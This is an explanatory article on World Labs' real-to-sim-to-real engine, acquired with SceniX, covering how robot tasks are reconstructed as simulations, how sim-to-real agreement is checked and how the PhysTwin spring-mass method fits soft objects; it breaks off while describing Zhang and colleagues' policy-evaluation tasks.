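# World Labs' real-to-sim-to-real engine for training and testing robots

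## What World Labs announced and the ideas behind it

On July 28, 2026, World Labs, a San Francisco company that builds AI models of three-dimensional space, described a system for training and testing robots in simulation. The system rebuilds one real task, such as packing a box with two robot arms, as an interactive simulation. It then creates thousands of variants with different clutter, friction, camera angles or starting positions, and trains and tests the robot's control program in them before the program runs on a physical robot. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) calls the approach real-to-sim-to-real, or R2S2R. The engine came from SceniX, a robotics and simulation company that World Labs had acquired on July 21. World Labs reported that control programs trained without real-world data had worked on physical robots, and that five of them had each run for an hour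 without human help. It also reported that test scores from 2,000 simulated trials of each version of a program predicted which versions would do better on physical robots. It said this combination of results was a first.

### The two companies

World Labs was founded in 2024. Its *About Us* names Fei-Fei Li, Justin Johnson, Ben Mildenhall and Christoph Lassner as the founders. Li, the chief executive, is best known for ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used to train a generation of image-recognition systems. The Decoder's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises one billion dollars for "spatial intelligence"* lists the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD among the company's backers. World Labs (2026) announced on September 28 that it had agreed to join AMD.

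The company's first product, Marble, generates 3D worlds from text, images, a video or a rough 3D layout. A viewer can move around in the resulting scene, which keeps its shape from one viewpoint to the next. World Labs' *Research & Insights* dates Marble's general release to November 12, 2025. SceniX signed up as an ordinary customer around that time. Fei-Fei Li did not know whose company it was. When she found out, she called one of its founders, Yunzhu Li, her former postdoctoral researcher. They told the story to Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz in a recorded talk, which is available as a machine transcript in StationLM's *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026). DeepTech深科技's *李飞飞买下昔日博后创业公司背后* (2026) gives the same account.

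Yunzhu Li is an assistant professor of computer science at Columbia University. He earned his doctorate at MIT under Antonio Torralba and Russ Tedrake before his Stanford postdoc, according to his Columbia Engineering faculty profile, *Yunzhu Li*. Changxi Zheng, also a Columbia professor, works on computer graphics and physics-based simulation and has spent time at the visual-effects company Weta and at Tencent. Sonny Hu, the third founder, is an engineering manager. He worked at Tencent and Amazon and led image-generation projects, according to *李飞飞，收购了一家机器人仿真公司* (周, 2026).

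Each company had something the other lacked. SceniX was already turning real scenes into simulations, but it did so by densely capturing everything in them, which Yunzhu Li described to Casado as "a little bit on the heavier side". World Labs could reconstruct a scene from a few images and generate the rest, but it had no robotics team. Fei-Fei Li said that robotics companies had been calling about Marble before the acquisition and that World Labs could not serve them. World Labs (2026) gave no price in its acquisition notice.

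### How a robot learns a task

The program that controls the robot is called a *policy*, and it is usually a neural network. It takes in the robot's current camera images and joint readings and outputs the next movement, for example a set of target angles for the joints. The robot moves, the cameras record a slightly different scene, and the policy runs again, often many times a second. The policy is a function a = π(o), where o is an observation and a is an action. Learning a task means finding values for the network's internal numbers, its weights, that make the whole sequence of actions end with the box packed.

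One common way to find the weights is to train the policy to copy people. In *teleoperation*, an operator steers the robot through the task from a distance, perhaps with a matching pair of arms or an exoskeleton. A computer records what the robot observes at each instant, o, and the action the operator makes it take, a. In the simplest version, training then adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the policy's action, π(o), and a over all the recorded pairs. A policy trained this way does well in situations close to the recorded ones, but a small mistake can take it into situations where it has no example to copy. For example, if the gripper drifts a centimetre to one side, the camera view can stop resembling any recording, which makes the next action worse, and the errors accumulate.

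Reinforcement learning replaces the operator with trial and error. The policy attempts the task, a reward scores the attempt (in the simplest case, 1 if the plug ends up in the socket and 0 if not), and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the policy makes its own mistakes during training, it can learn to recover from them. But it may need millions of attempts, and the early ones are close to random, which can damage an expensive arm.

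Many teams now start from a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, rather than an untrained network. A VLA takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces actions. It has learned first from large amounts of images and text, then from recordings of robots. A team post-trains the VLA on its own task, usually with more demonstrations. World-action models, a newer and related kind, also predict how the scene will change. With either kind, the team periodically saves a copy of the policy during training, called a *checkpoint*. Later checkpoints are not reliably better than earlier ones, so somebody has to test them.

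### Why hardware is slow

World Labs argues that the main obstacle in robot learning is now a shortage of experience and tests, more than the design of the networks. Language models can learn from text already on the internet, but there is no comparable store of robot experience. A useful record has to include what the robot did and what happened as a result, and ordinary video leaves out the robot's actions. Teams therefore produce the data themselves. Each attempt occupies a robot, and someone then has to reset the objects, recover from any failure and maintain the machine.

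Teleoperation also limits a robot's speed. Operators working through an exoskeleton are slower than people doing the same job with their hands, and a policy that copies them learns to move at their pace. Yunzhu Li told Casado that many of SceniX's clients want robots faster than people. Playing the recorded movements back at double speed isn't enough, because gravity stays the same while the movements speed up. An object that sat still in a slow grip may swing or slip in a fast one. A simulator can let the policy practise at the higher speed with these effects included.

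Testing may be the worse problem. In the same talk, according to StationLM, Yunzhu Li asked how long it takes to tell a checkpoint that succeeds 90 percent of the time from one that succeeds 92 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a team needs about 3,200 trials of each checkpoint. If a trial and its reset take two minutes, that comes to more than a hundred hours of robot time per checkpoint, for a single task under a single set of conditions. Larger differences take far fewer trials to detect, but a product close to deployment improves in small steps. Genesis AI, another robotics company, uses simulation for the same reason. Its *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* says that real experiments limit how quickly the company can evaluate candidate models, while in simulation the limit is computing power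 rather than hours of real-world testing.

Walking robots have learned in simulation with great success, but robots that handle objects have lagged behind. Yunzhu Li explained why in an interview with Robotics & Automation News (2026) shortly before the sale. A walking robot mostly has to control its own body, which its makers designed and can model well. If it kicks a rock and stays upright, it doesn't matter where the rock goes. A robot whose job is to move the rock has to get the rock's final position and rotation right, and those depend on the rock's shape, weight and friction with the ground, none of which the robot's makers chose.

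### What a simulator computes

A physics simulator keeps a *state*: the position, orientation and velocity of every object, and the angle of every robot joint. It updates the state in short time steps, typically a few thousandths of a second or less. In each step, the program adds up the forces from gravity, the motors and anything springy. It then checks which shapes are touching and solves for the contact forces that keep them from passing through one another. It also calculates friction at each contact. In the standard model, this sideways force cannot exceed μ times the force pressing the two surfaces together, where μ is the friction coefficient. If holding the surfaces still would take more force than that, they slide. The program then uses the total force F on an object of mass m to update its velocity, v′ = v + (F/m)Δt, and then its position, x′ = x + v′Δt. (Rotation works the same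 way with torques.) At intervals, it also renders the scene as the robot's cameras would record it, sends the images to the policy, and applies the action the policy returns.

A policy that works in this loop may still fail on the real robot. Roboticists call the cause the *sim-to-real gap*, and World Labs divides it into visual, geometric and dynamic differences. Visual differences arise when, for example, the simulated table is too clean or the light falls differently, and a network that learned to find the cube by its shading may then get the cube's position wrong. Geometric differences are errors of shape and position, such as a hole two millimetres too wide in the simulation or a camera tilted one degree from where the model has it. Dynamic differences affect how things move under force, and include errors in friction, weight, the stiffness of a cable and the delay in a motor. They are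 the hardest to measure, because a photograph does not reveal them, and they can matter most in tasks with a lot of contact. For example, a small error in the friction coefficient can change whether a box flap slides under a finger or sticks to it.

World Labs describes a simulation as *aligned* when the same robot actions lead to the same observations and outcomes in it as in reality. No simulation meets that definition exactly, but Yunzhu Li says in both the interview and the talk that a simulator only needs to capture the parts of the world that matter for the task. For example, four-legged robots can walk through snow and bushes without anyone having simulated each snowflake.

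Those robots were trained with *domain randomization*, in which the simulator draws new values for friction, mass, lighting, object positions and other conditions from set ranges on every attempt. A policy that has to succeed across all of them cannot rely on any one value, and if the real values lie inside the ranges, the real world is just one more variation. Ranges that are too narrow may miss reality, while very wide ones make the task harder to learn and tend to produce overly cautious movements. Randomization also varies only the quantities that the simulator includes. If the program models a cable as a stiff rod, varying the friction will not teach a policy how the cable bends. This is the argument for rebuilding the real task first. The reconstruction supplies the right structure and a sensible centre for each range, and randomization covers measurement errors.

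Such a reconstruction usually needs two descriptions of the same scene. The first, *Gaussian splatting*, represents it as a very large number of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs, each with its own position, size, orientation and opacity. Software adjusts the blobs until drawing them reproduces photographs taken from known viewpoints. It can then draw the scene from new viewpoints, often very realistically. But the blobs have no definite surface for a gripper to press against. The second description, a *mesh*, provides one by representing an object's surface as a net of flat triangles, which most physics engines use to detect contact. Marble produces both, with splats for viewing and a simpler mesh for collisions, but the two may not match. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) acknowledges that a generated mesh can also look right while being the wrong size or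 passing through itself.

### Ways of checking a simulation

There are two ways to compare a simulation with the real thing, and they test different properties. In an *open-loop replay*, the real and simulated robots carry out the same fixed list of actions without reacting to anything. If the box closes in only one of the runs, the fault lies in the simulation or its starting state, since no policy was making choices. The comparison is strict in that nothing corrects an early error, so it can grow until the end of the run. But the replay covers only one path through the task, and it cannot show whether the simulated images would mislead a policy, since no policy uses them.

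In a *closed-loop rollout*, the policy chooses each action from what it observes, so the simulator's images matter as much as its physics. Feedback can hide a simulator error, as when the policy tries again after the cube slips from its grasp. It can also enlarge one, as when a small difference in shading leads the policy to take different actions. World Labs used open-loop replays to check its reconstructions and closed-loop rollouts for its results on testing policies. Agreement in the replays therefore does not by itself establish that a policy will score the same in simulation as on the real robot.

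The scores also depend on which conditions a team tests. Conditions inside the range on which the policy trained are *in distribution*, or ID, and those outside it are *out of distribution*, or OOD. In World Labs' main test of evaluation, a robot passes a cube from one hand to the other, and the labels refer only to whether the cube starts inside or outside the region used in post-training. An unfamiliar object, a different table or another robot would also be out of distribution, and success with a displaced cube is little evidence that the policy could handle any of them. Roboticists speak of *zero-shot transfer* when a policy from simulation runs on a real robot with no further training on real data. The term describes only the policy's training, and the people who built the simulation may have measured the real task at length.

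### Renderers, simulators and planners

World Labs set out the reasoning behind the engine in an essay on June 3, 2026, seven weeks before it acquired SceniX. In the essay, World Labs tries to clarify the term *world model*, which researchers apply to video generators, game-like environments and physics engines. The term generally means a learned model that generates an environment or predicts how one changes. World Labs uses the loop from reinforcement-learning textbooks, in which an agent takes an action, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives a partial view of that state as an observation before acting again. It classifies systems by which part of the loop they produce.

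A *renderer* produces observations, meaning pixels for people to look at. Video generators are renderers, including interactive ones such as Google's Genie 3. Their output has to look right, but the buildings in a generated drone shot may not keep a consistent shape when someone tries to drive between them. A *simulator* produces state, with geometry and physics that a person or program can use in calculations. A *planner* produces actions from an observation and a goal. Any robot policy, including a VLA, is a planner in this scheme.

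World Labs calls the simulator the linchpin of the three, arguing that the other two depend on geometry, physics and dynamics. From a full state, it argues, one can work out both how a scene looks and what an action would do to it, whereas a model that only renders or only plans can't perform the other two functions. A second, practical reason given in the essay is that agents can practise and be tested in a simulator. World Labs also acknowledges that simulators are short of data, since 3D scenes with known materials and physical properties are far rarer than video.

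The classification is useful, but the essay overstates the case for giving simulators priority. A policy takes in pixels, so if a video model could accurately predict what the cameras would record after each action, a policy could be trained inside it without anyone writing out the state. Casado raised a similar point in the talk, saying that many of the robotics companies he meets now build on video models. Yunzhu Li replied that many existing video models are inconsistent. An object that the robot pushes may vanish, and a policy cannot learn to push from that. Better models could fix this problem, and Li seemed to accept that, since he expects the simulator to move from mostly physics towards mostly learning as real data accumulates. The essay also predicts that the three kinds of model will eventually merge into one.

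Casado also relayed an objection, which he attributed to the prominent robot-learning researcher Sergey Levine and others, that every simulation eventually departs from the physical world, so real data remains essential. Yunzhu Li did not dispute the need for real data and said that SceniX collects it. Fei-Fei Li answered that simulation, unlike recordings, can play out events that have not happened, and she cited self-driving cars as a precedent because their makers rely heavily on simulated driving. That precedent is valid, but driving is an easier case because a car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a robot plugging in a cable touches them constantly and so depends on the contact forces that are hardest to simulate accurately.

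## How a real task is rebuilt as a simulation

The real-to-sim half of World Labs' engine turns a physical robot task into an interactive copy. Yunzhu Li says in StationLM's transcript that some customers need only this half because they want somewhere to test the robots they already have. World Labs uses box packing with two robot arms as its main example.

### Recording the scene

World Labs records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task. The robot is easy to model because its manufacturer can supply the arm lengths and joint limits, although World Labs acknowledges that real robots and cameras can differ from their specifications. For example, an arm that responds a twentieth of a second late may miss a box flap that is already swinging shut. A cardboard box usually comes with no such data, so the engineers have to estimate the shape,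 weight and friction of the box and everything that goes into it.

Demonstrations can help here because, unlike a photograph, they show how the box moves when pushed. An engineer can adjust the simulated weight and friction until the simulated box moves the same way. But demonstrations are also real data. World Labs says its policies learn with "zero real-world training data", which can be true of the policies even if the simulations they learn in depend on recordings of the task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that claims of zero-shot transfer account for every such use of real data, including to choose checkpoints.

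*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from SceniX and Columbia, shows the kind of work involved. The team scanned an empty robot workspace with an iPhone app and then scanned each object separately. They split the scans into robot, objects and background, and aligned the scanned robot with its engineering model by matching 2,000 points on each segment of the arm. The phone camera recorded colours differently from the robot's cameras, so the team fitted a correction to five pairs of real and simulated images. Without the correction, one policy pushed a T-shaped block differently in simulation, although the physics had not changed.

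Each task needed scanning only once, but the scanning still took equipment and manual work. World Labs hopes to reduce that work with its generative models, including *Atlas* (2026), which reconstructs scenes from ordinary images and video.

### Cables and cardboard

The next decision is how to represent each object. A wooden block is simple to represent. Twelve numbers describe its motion: three for position, three for orientation and six for the corresponding velocities. Its shape never changes, so a mesh, a weight and a friction coefficient are enough to simulate most of what it will do on a table.

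A cable has no single position or orientation. If a program represents it as 50 points, it needs 150 numbers for their positions and another 150 for their velocities, and has to calculate how each section resists bending, twisting and stretching. Small measurement errors also matter more. The bending stiffness of a uniform round rod grows with the fourth power of its diameter, so a simulated cable that is 5 percent too thick is about 22 percent too stiff. Real cables aren't uniform rods. Copper strands slide past one another inside the jacket, and a cable that has spent months on a spool stays partly curled.

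Many robot simulators avoid the problem by treating a cable as a chain of short rigid links. *DeformX* (2026), a paper on simulating wires and ropes, argues that such chains don't capture how a slender object bends, twists and shears. Zhang and colleagues tried a chain in IsaacLab, Nvidia's robot-learning simulator, for a task in which a robot threads a rope through a clip. Their policies' success rates in simulation had a correlation of only 0.237 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. IsaacLab's images also looked less realistic than those of the team's own simulator, so the chain may not be the only cause of the low correlation. The team could not get IsaacLab to simulate a plush toy stably, and their own simulator models the toy as 3,095 small masses connected by springs.

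Cardboard has different problems. A flap bends easily along its crease and resists bending elsewhere. After folding, it springs partly back, and how far depends on how often and how sharply it has bent before. When several flaps close, a slight difference in timing can decide which one ends up on top. A box whose flaps don't bend is useless for training a packing robot, however realistic it looks, according to *李飞飞World Labs收购SceniX，物理AI训练正从“采数据”走向“造世界”* (允中, 2026), an article that also promotes another company's simulation products.

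Cardboard also resists stretching far more than it resists bending, which makes it slow to simulate. With the simple update rule described earlier, a mass m on a spring of stiffness k stays stable only if the time step is shorter than 2√(m/k). For a one-gram piece of cardboard and a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the limit is about 0.6 milliseconds. If the stiffness is a hundred times greater, the limit drops to 0.06 milliseconds, and the program needs ten times as many steps to simulate each second. Other solvers can take longer steps, but some damp the motion, so a flap that should spring back may settle too gently.

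World Labs says it combines different representations and modelling techniques according to what matters for each task. For the box, it might make sense to treat each flap as a rigid panel on a springy hinge. That would take little computation and probably be good enough if the robot pushes near the edges, but it would fail if a finger pressed on the middle of a flap and made it bow. World Labs noted in its June essay that simulations in which rigid objects, soft objects, cloth and fluids all interact take orders of magnitude more computation than simulations of one kind of material, so a team that wants to run thousands of trials of every checkpoint can't model everything in full detail.

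### The other demonstrations

World Labs also shows paired real and simulated runs of four more tasks. The cube handover is probably the easiest to simulate. An ALOHA, a two-armed tabletop robot design first developed at Stanford, passes a cube from one gripper to the other. The cube keeps its shape, so the hard part is simulating when both grippers hold it, because a slight misalignment makes them pull against each other.

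The ALOHA also inserts an elastic cable. The fit is tight, so an error of a millimetre or two may make the insertion fail, and the cable pushes back on the gripper as it bends. In the cable-routing task, a YAM, a small arm from the company I2RT, has to guide a cable along a path. The gripper controls only the part it holds, and the rest of the cable moves according to its stiffness and whatever it rubs against.

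In the largest scene, a robot has to work a power cord around a refrigerator. The robot is an RB-Y1, a wheeled machine from Rainbow Robotics with a humanlike torso and two arms. The refrigerator can block the cameras' view of the cord. A small error in a joint's angle also displaces the hand more on a larger robot. One degree at the shoulder moves a hand 80 centimetres away by about 14 millimetres.

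The cable tasks are the more impressive evidence, since many existing simulators can already simulate a cube. They also suggest that World Labs did not build the system around one robot or one kind of object.

### Replaying the same actions

World Labs checks each reconstruction with an open-loop replay. In the box-packing pair, it reports closely matched observations, object motion and outcomes.

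This is good evidence that the simulation has the important contacts roughly right. Packing a box involves a long series of contacts, and an error in an early one affects later ones.

The result also depends on the starting positions and the rules of the test. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) found that a small error in an object's starting position can change when the hand touches it, which may turn a real success into a simulated failure. When a replay failed, the researchers moved the object slightly and tried again until the replay succeeded or reached a retry limit. Replays of 97.8 percent of their recordings eventually succeeded. This method was reasonable for producing training data, which was their purpose, but would be too lenient for testing a simulator. *RoboSnap* (2026) does not adjust object positions in its own reconstructed scenes in response to failed replays.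 A matched pair of videos is stronger evidence under that rule, and stronger still if the engineers did not use the same recording to tune the simulation.

Zhang and colleagues published a more informative kind of result, because they replayed failures as well as successes. They took the actions that real policies had chosen during tests, ran them in the simulator and compared the outcomes:

| Task | Episodes | Same outcome | Success only in simulation | Success only in reality |
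|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a plush toy | 300 | 238 | 37 | 25 |
| Threading a rope through a clip | 405 | 353 | 28 | 24 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 192 | 174 | 1 | 17 |

The outcomes matched in 79, 87 and 91 percent of episodes, which is impressive for open-loop replays involving soft objects. However, the overall success rates make the rope simulation look more accurate than it is. The rope replays succeeded 304 times and the real runs 300 times, a difference of one percentage point, but 52 individual episodes ended differently and the errors happened to cancel. The errors did not cancel for the T-shaped block, which was too hard to push into place in the simulator, possibly because of small errors in friction and starting position. The plush toy was slightly too easy to pack, which the team suspected was due to the simulator's simplified treatment of contact and friction.

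### What a replay can miss

A replay tests only the movements in the recording. Suppose the friction coefficient between a robot finger and a cardboard flap is 0.4 in reality and 0.5 in the simulation. The finger slips when the tangent of its pushing angle, measured from the perpendicular to the surface, exceeds the friction coefficient. This happens at about 22 degrees in reality and about 27 in the simulation. If the recorded robot pushed at 15 degrees, the finger sticks in both runs and the replay matches despite the error. But a policy that pushes at 24 degrees would close the simulated flap and slip off the real one.

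*ReVeal* (2026) replays recordings in which the robot touches nothing, and adjusts the simulated controller until the simulated joint positions match the recorded ones. This is a sound way to calibrate the arms, but it doesn't measure friction or the stiffness of objects. *ReVeal* therefore tests policies separately, with 50 closed-loop episodes for each task and policy in every reconstruction and another 50 in the real workspace.

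Suppose a robot slides a cube across a table in 20 steps, and in each step the real cube slips 0.2 millimetres further sideways than the simulated one. If the robot replays the same motions in both runs, the slips add up to 4 millimetres, and both runs succeed as long as the task allows an error of 5 millimetres. A policy that reacts to what it observes can shrink such an error or make it much larger.

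Now suppose a policy chooses each movement from the camera image. Let e be the distance in millimetres between the real and simulated cubes. If the policy's reaction multiplies that distance by k before the next slip, then

eₜ₊₁ = k·eₜ + 0.2.

A policy that removes a fifth of the difference at each step has k = 0.8, and the difference never reaches 1 millimetre. If the policy instead increases the difference by a fifth at each step, k = 1.2. The difference then goes from 0.2 to 0.44 to 0.73 millimetres, passes 5 at the tenth step and reaches 37 at the twentieth, even though the simulator's friction error is the same in every case. Policies that copy demonstrations are prone to this kind of growth. A real policy doesn't have a constant k, and may correct errors in open space but enlarge them near an obstacle.

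*SceneRig* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both replay and closed-loop agreement for a system that rebuilds a scene from a single image. Recorded movements succeeded in 80 percent of its replays, compared with 36 percent for an earlier system. When policies ran in closed loop, the simulated and real outcomes agreed in 69 percent of episodes, up from 54 percent. Better reconstructions improved both results, but almost a third of the closed-loop episodes still ended differently. The two tests measure different things, so a good replay rate can't replace a closed-loop comparison. These figures don't predict how World Labs' simulations would score, because World Labs starts with much more information than one image.

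*Physical AI* gives a hypothetical example of a simulation that is right for most of a task but wrong at the most important step. A robot fails to open a drawer in an office kitchen, and engineers rebuild the scene from the robot's logs and a scan. The simulated robot approaches the drawer just as the real one did, but opens it easily. The shapes and positions may be accurate, but the simulation does not reproduce whatever made the real drawer hard to open.

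### From one task to thousands

World Labs creates variations of a reconstructed task by changing its appearance, object arrangement, clutter, physics, robot state and camera viewpoint. For box packing, this could mean dimmer light, a box turned 20 degrees, a roll of tape on the table, heavier contents, arms that start in a different pose and a camera mounted slightly higher. Five settings for each of these six properties would give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, though engineers usually draw values at random rather than work through every combination.

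The original replay supports some of these variants better than others. Changing the box's colour or the camera position doesn't change the physics, so the physical check still applies, although the new images may contain errors. If the box starts ten centimetres to the left, the recorded movements miss it, and a comparison with reality requires moving the real box and recording a new run. Clutter adds objects that the original check may not have included. Changing friction or weight alters values that the replay helped to confirm.

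The variants can still be useful for training if together they cover the boxes the policy will handle. But a mistake in the basic model, such as flaps that never spring back, carries over to every variant. Choosing random values independently can also produce objects that don't exist. For example, thick cardboard is heavier and stiffer than thin cardboard, so a simulator that varies weight and stiffness separately will generate some heavy, floppy boxes.

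Yunzhu Li says in the StationLM transcript that simulation lets a team know exactly which range of conditions it has covered. This is true of the simulator's settings, but it applies to a real warehouse only if someone also measures the warehouse's boxes, lighting and floor space and checks that they fall within the range. A few extra replays near the edges of the range, such as one with the heaviest box and one with the most slippery, would be a fairly easy way to check whether the simulation still works there.

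### What World Labs has not published

World Labs' post doesn't name the physics solver. The omission matters most for the cables and cardboard, where the solver affects how much an object stretches, how quickly it stops moving and how long each trial takes to compute. Without knowing the solver, another laboratory can't reproduce the simulations or judge which materials are likely to be simulated inaccurately.

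The post also gives no error measures for the replays. "Closely matched" could mean a difference of one millimetre or ten. A ten-millimetre error might be acceptable for dropping an item into a large box but too large for plugging in a cable connector. World Labs could have reported how far the real and simulated objects drifted apart over time and how many outcomes matched across many replays, as Zhang and colleagues did.

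World Labs doesn't say how much time and labour each task required, so it is hard to judge the claim that the engine makes robot development faster and cheaper. If a reconstruction takes one engineer two weeks, it could be worthwhile after the first close comparison between checkpoints, which might otherwise need more than a hundred hours of robot time per checkpoint. If it takes a specialist team three months, a company with a single simple task may be better off testing on hardware.

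The post doesn't include the number of failed reconstructions. The five paired demonstrations show that the method can work on quite different tasks, but it would be far less reliable if those five successes took fifty attempts rather than six. A customer with a new kind of cable or package would want to know the success rate before paying for a reconstruction.

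## The founders' published method for soft objects

World Labs has not published the method behind its cable and cardboard simulations, but two of SceniX's founders had already published work on the same problem. *PhysTwin* (Jiang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) turns short videos of people handling soft objects into simulations of those objects. Its six authors, including Yunzhu Li, list Columbia or the University of Illinois as their affiliation, not SceniX. Zhang and colleagues used PhysTwin to simulate the objects in their robot study, and eight of that study's ten authors, including Li and Changxi Zheng, list SceniX.

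The World Labs engine may work in a similar way, but this is inferred mainly from a remark Li made in the talk with Casado. According to StationLM, Li described SceniX's work as "dense reconstruction of the environment", covering appearance, geometry and dynamics. The published method covers all three, but so would some other methods. World Labs does not mention springs in its post. It also uses different techniques for different tasks, so it might simulate a cable with springs and a box flap with something else.

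### Masses and springs

PhysTwin represents an object as a cloud of small masses. Wherever two masses are closer than a set distance, the program puts a spring between them, up to a maximum number of springs per mass. The force on mass i is

Fᵢ = Σⱼ [kᵢⱼ(dᵢⱼ − lᵢⱼ)uᵢⱼ − γ(vᵢ − vⱼ)] + Eᵢ,

where the sum runs over every mass j that shares a spring with i. In the first term, kᵢⱼ is the spring's stiffness, dᵢⱼ its current length, lᵢⱼ its length at rest and uᵢⱼ the direction from i to j. For example, if a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre has a rest length of 10 millimetres and something stretches it to 12, it pulls its two ends together with a force of 0.2 newtons. The second term is damping. It opposes any difference in velocity between the two masses, so that the object stops wobbling after a while. Eᵢ covers everything from outside, such as gravity, collisions and the pull of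 a hand.

The program then updates velocities and positions by the rule described earlier, with a small extra drag on the velocity. When two masses come very close, or a mass hits another object, the program changes their velocities directly to push them apart.

This model is attractive because one program can simulate a rope, a stuffed animal, a cloth and a delivery package, with only the arrangement of the masses and the stiffness of the springs changing. If the springs are stiff enough, it can even imitate a rigid object, which is how Zhang and colleagues simulated their T-shaped block.

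### Fitting the model to a video

PhysTwin estimates an object's stiffness from video, because there is no published value to look up for something like a particular plush sloth. Three depth cameras record a person lifting, stretching or squeezing the object for one to ten seconds. Software separates the hand from the object and tracks points on both, using the depth readings to locate those points in 3D. The cameras never capture the whole object, so a generative model called TRELLIS produces a complete shape from one image. The program then scales, turns and bends that shape until it fits the first frame.

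The tracked points on the hand become control points, connected by springs to nearby masses. In the simulation, the control points follow the path of the real hand and drag the object along. If the stiffnesses are right, the rest of the object should move as it did in the video.

The program measures the mismatch in two ways. A shape error measures the distance from each point the cameras observed to the nearest simulated point. A motion error tracks individual points and compares each with its simulated counterpart. The shape error alone would miss some mistakes. For example, if a rope slides lengthwise through a hand, its outline barely changes although every point on it has moved.

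A single spring is enough to show how the fitting works. Suppose a 100-gram mass slides without friction on a table, attached to a wall by a spring. Someone pulls it 20 millimetres away from its resting position and lets go. A camera records it 15.9 millimetres from the resting position after 0.03 seconds and 6.9 millimetres after 0.06 seconds. The simulator can run the same experiment with several guesses for the stiffness, using time steps of 0.01 seconds:

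| Stiffness (N/m) | Position at 0.03 s (mm) | Position at 0.06 s (mm) | Sum of squared errors (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.6 | 12.1 | 30.6 |
| 30 | 16.5 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| 35 | 15.9 | 6.9 | less than 0.01 |
| 40 | 15.4 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

A stiffness of about 35 newtons per metre fits best. Trying values one by one works for a single spring but would take far too long for thousands, so the program can use the slope of the error. At 30 newtons per metre, the error falls by about 1.3 for each extra newton per metre, so the spring should be stiffer. Raising the stiffness by three times the slope gives 33.9, and repeating the step gives 34.8. This is gradient descent, the same basic procedure that trains neural networks.

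The motion in the example depends only on the stiffness divided by the mass, so a 200-gram mass on a spring of 70 newtons per metre would move identically, and video is not enough to tell the two apart. *MorphTwin* (Hong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a paper co-written by PhysTwin's first author that extends the method, fixes the density for this reason and fits only the elastic behaviour. A simulated toy with the wrong mass may still look right when a hand moves it around, but the forces on a robot's gripper will be wrong. That could matter in the simulator of Zhang and colleagues, where the gripper stops closing once the contact force reaches a threshold.

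The model of a real object has tens of thousands of springs, and some of its unknowns have no slope for gradient descent to follow. For example, a slight increase in the connection distance may change nothing, or it may add a new spring. PhysTwin therefore starts with a trial-and-error search that assumes one stiffness for the whole object. The search tries many combinations of that stiffness, the connection distance, the number of neighbours and the contact settings, and concentrates on combinations similar to those that work best. Gradient descent then adjusts each spring's stiffness separately and refines the contact settings.

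Predictions were more accurate with both stages than with either alone. Jiang and colleagues fitted 22 recordings using only the first 70 percent of each, then predicted the rest. The average error of the tracked points was 22 millimetres with both stages, 25 with the search alone and 34 with gradient descent alone. GS-Dynamics, a neural-network simulator from the same laboratory, had an error of 70 millimetres.

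The team also tested whether a model fitted to one interaction could predict a different one, such as two hands stretching a toy's legs after a video of one hand lifting it. Across 22 such tests, the average error was 18 millimetres, compared with 38 for GS-Dynamics. This result matters more for robotics than the first, because a robot will rarely repeat the movements in the original video. An error of about two centimetres may be acceptable when dropping a soft toy into a large box, but it would ruin a simulation of plugging in a cable. The videos include some quick movements, so the errors might be smaller for a slow robot.

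Hong and colleagues found that fitting with PhysTwin on one consumer graphics card took about 5 minutes for rope-like objects, 8 for solid ones and 72 for cloth and other sheets.

### Making the picture move

The springs determine how the object moves, but a policy needs camera images. PhysTwin covers the object with Gaussian splats and fits their colours and sizes to the first frame of the video. The splats then have to follow the masses.

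At every step, the program knows how far each mass has moved. It also estimates how the object has turned around that mass, by finding the rotation that best explains how the neighbouring masses have moved relative to it. Each splat then takes a weighted average of the movements of its nearest masses:

p′ = Σₖ wₖ[Rₖ(p − xₖ) + xₖ + Tₖ].

Here p is the old centre of the splat and p′ the new one, while xₖ, Rₖ and Tₖ are the old position, rotation and displacement of mass k. The weights wₖ add up to 1 and are inversely proportional to each mass's distance from the splat. For example, if a splat lies 1 millimetre from one mass and 3 millimetres from another, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If neither mass rotates, and the nearer one moves 4 millimetres while the farther one moves 8 in the same direction, the splat moves 5 millimetres. Animators use the same technique, called linear blend skinning,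 to make a character's skin follow its skeleton.

The rotations matter when a toy's arm swings through a right angle, because the splats on its surface must turn with it. Jiang and colleagues also keep every splat round, since long thin ones can stick out as spikes when the object bends. One weakness is that the colours come from the first frame. If a fold was in shadow in that frame, the dark patch stays on the fabric after someone opens the fold, and a policy that relies on shading might react to it.

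### Testing real policies in the simulator

Zhang and colleagues asked whether such a simulation could predict how well policies would do on a real robot. They used an xArm 7 arm with one camera on its wrist and another fixed to the table. Because the wrist camera's view changes whenever the arm moves, they could not use the common shortcut of pasting simulated objects over a photograph of the real background. With splats, the program can render the scene from wherever the camera goes. It assigns each splat on the robot to the nearest segment of the arm, so that the scanned arm bends at its joints.

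The colour correction mentioned earlier replaces each colour value p in the scan with c₀ + c₁p + c₂p², using separate coefficients for red, green and blue. The coefficients come from a least-squares fit to the pairs of real and simulated images, with bright pixels given more weight so that the dark tabletop does not dominate. The team also fixed the exposure and white balance of the real cameras, since a single correction would not stay accurate if those settings kept changing.

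For objects, Zhang and colleagues added robot contact to PhysTwin. The gripper holds an object through friction with its fingers, so a weak or badly placed grasp can slip. Many simulators instead attach a soft object to the gripper once it closes, so the robot cannot drop it.

All three tasks leave little room for error. In toy packing, the arm has to fit a plush sloth into a small box with no limb sticking out. In rope routing, it threads a cotton rope into a clip while holding the rope some distance from the clip, so it has to allow for how the rope hangs. In the third task, it pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle.

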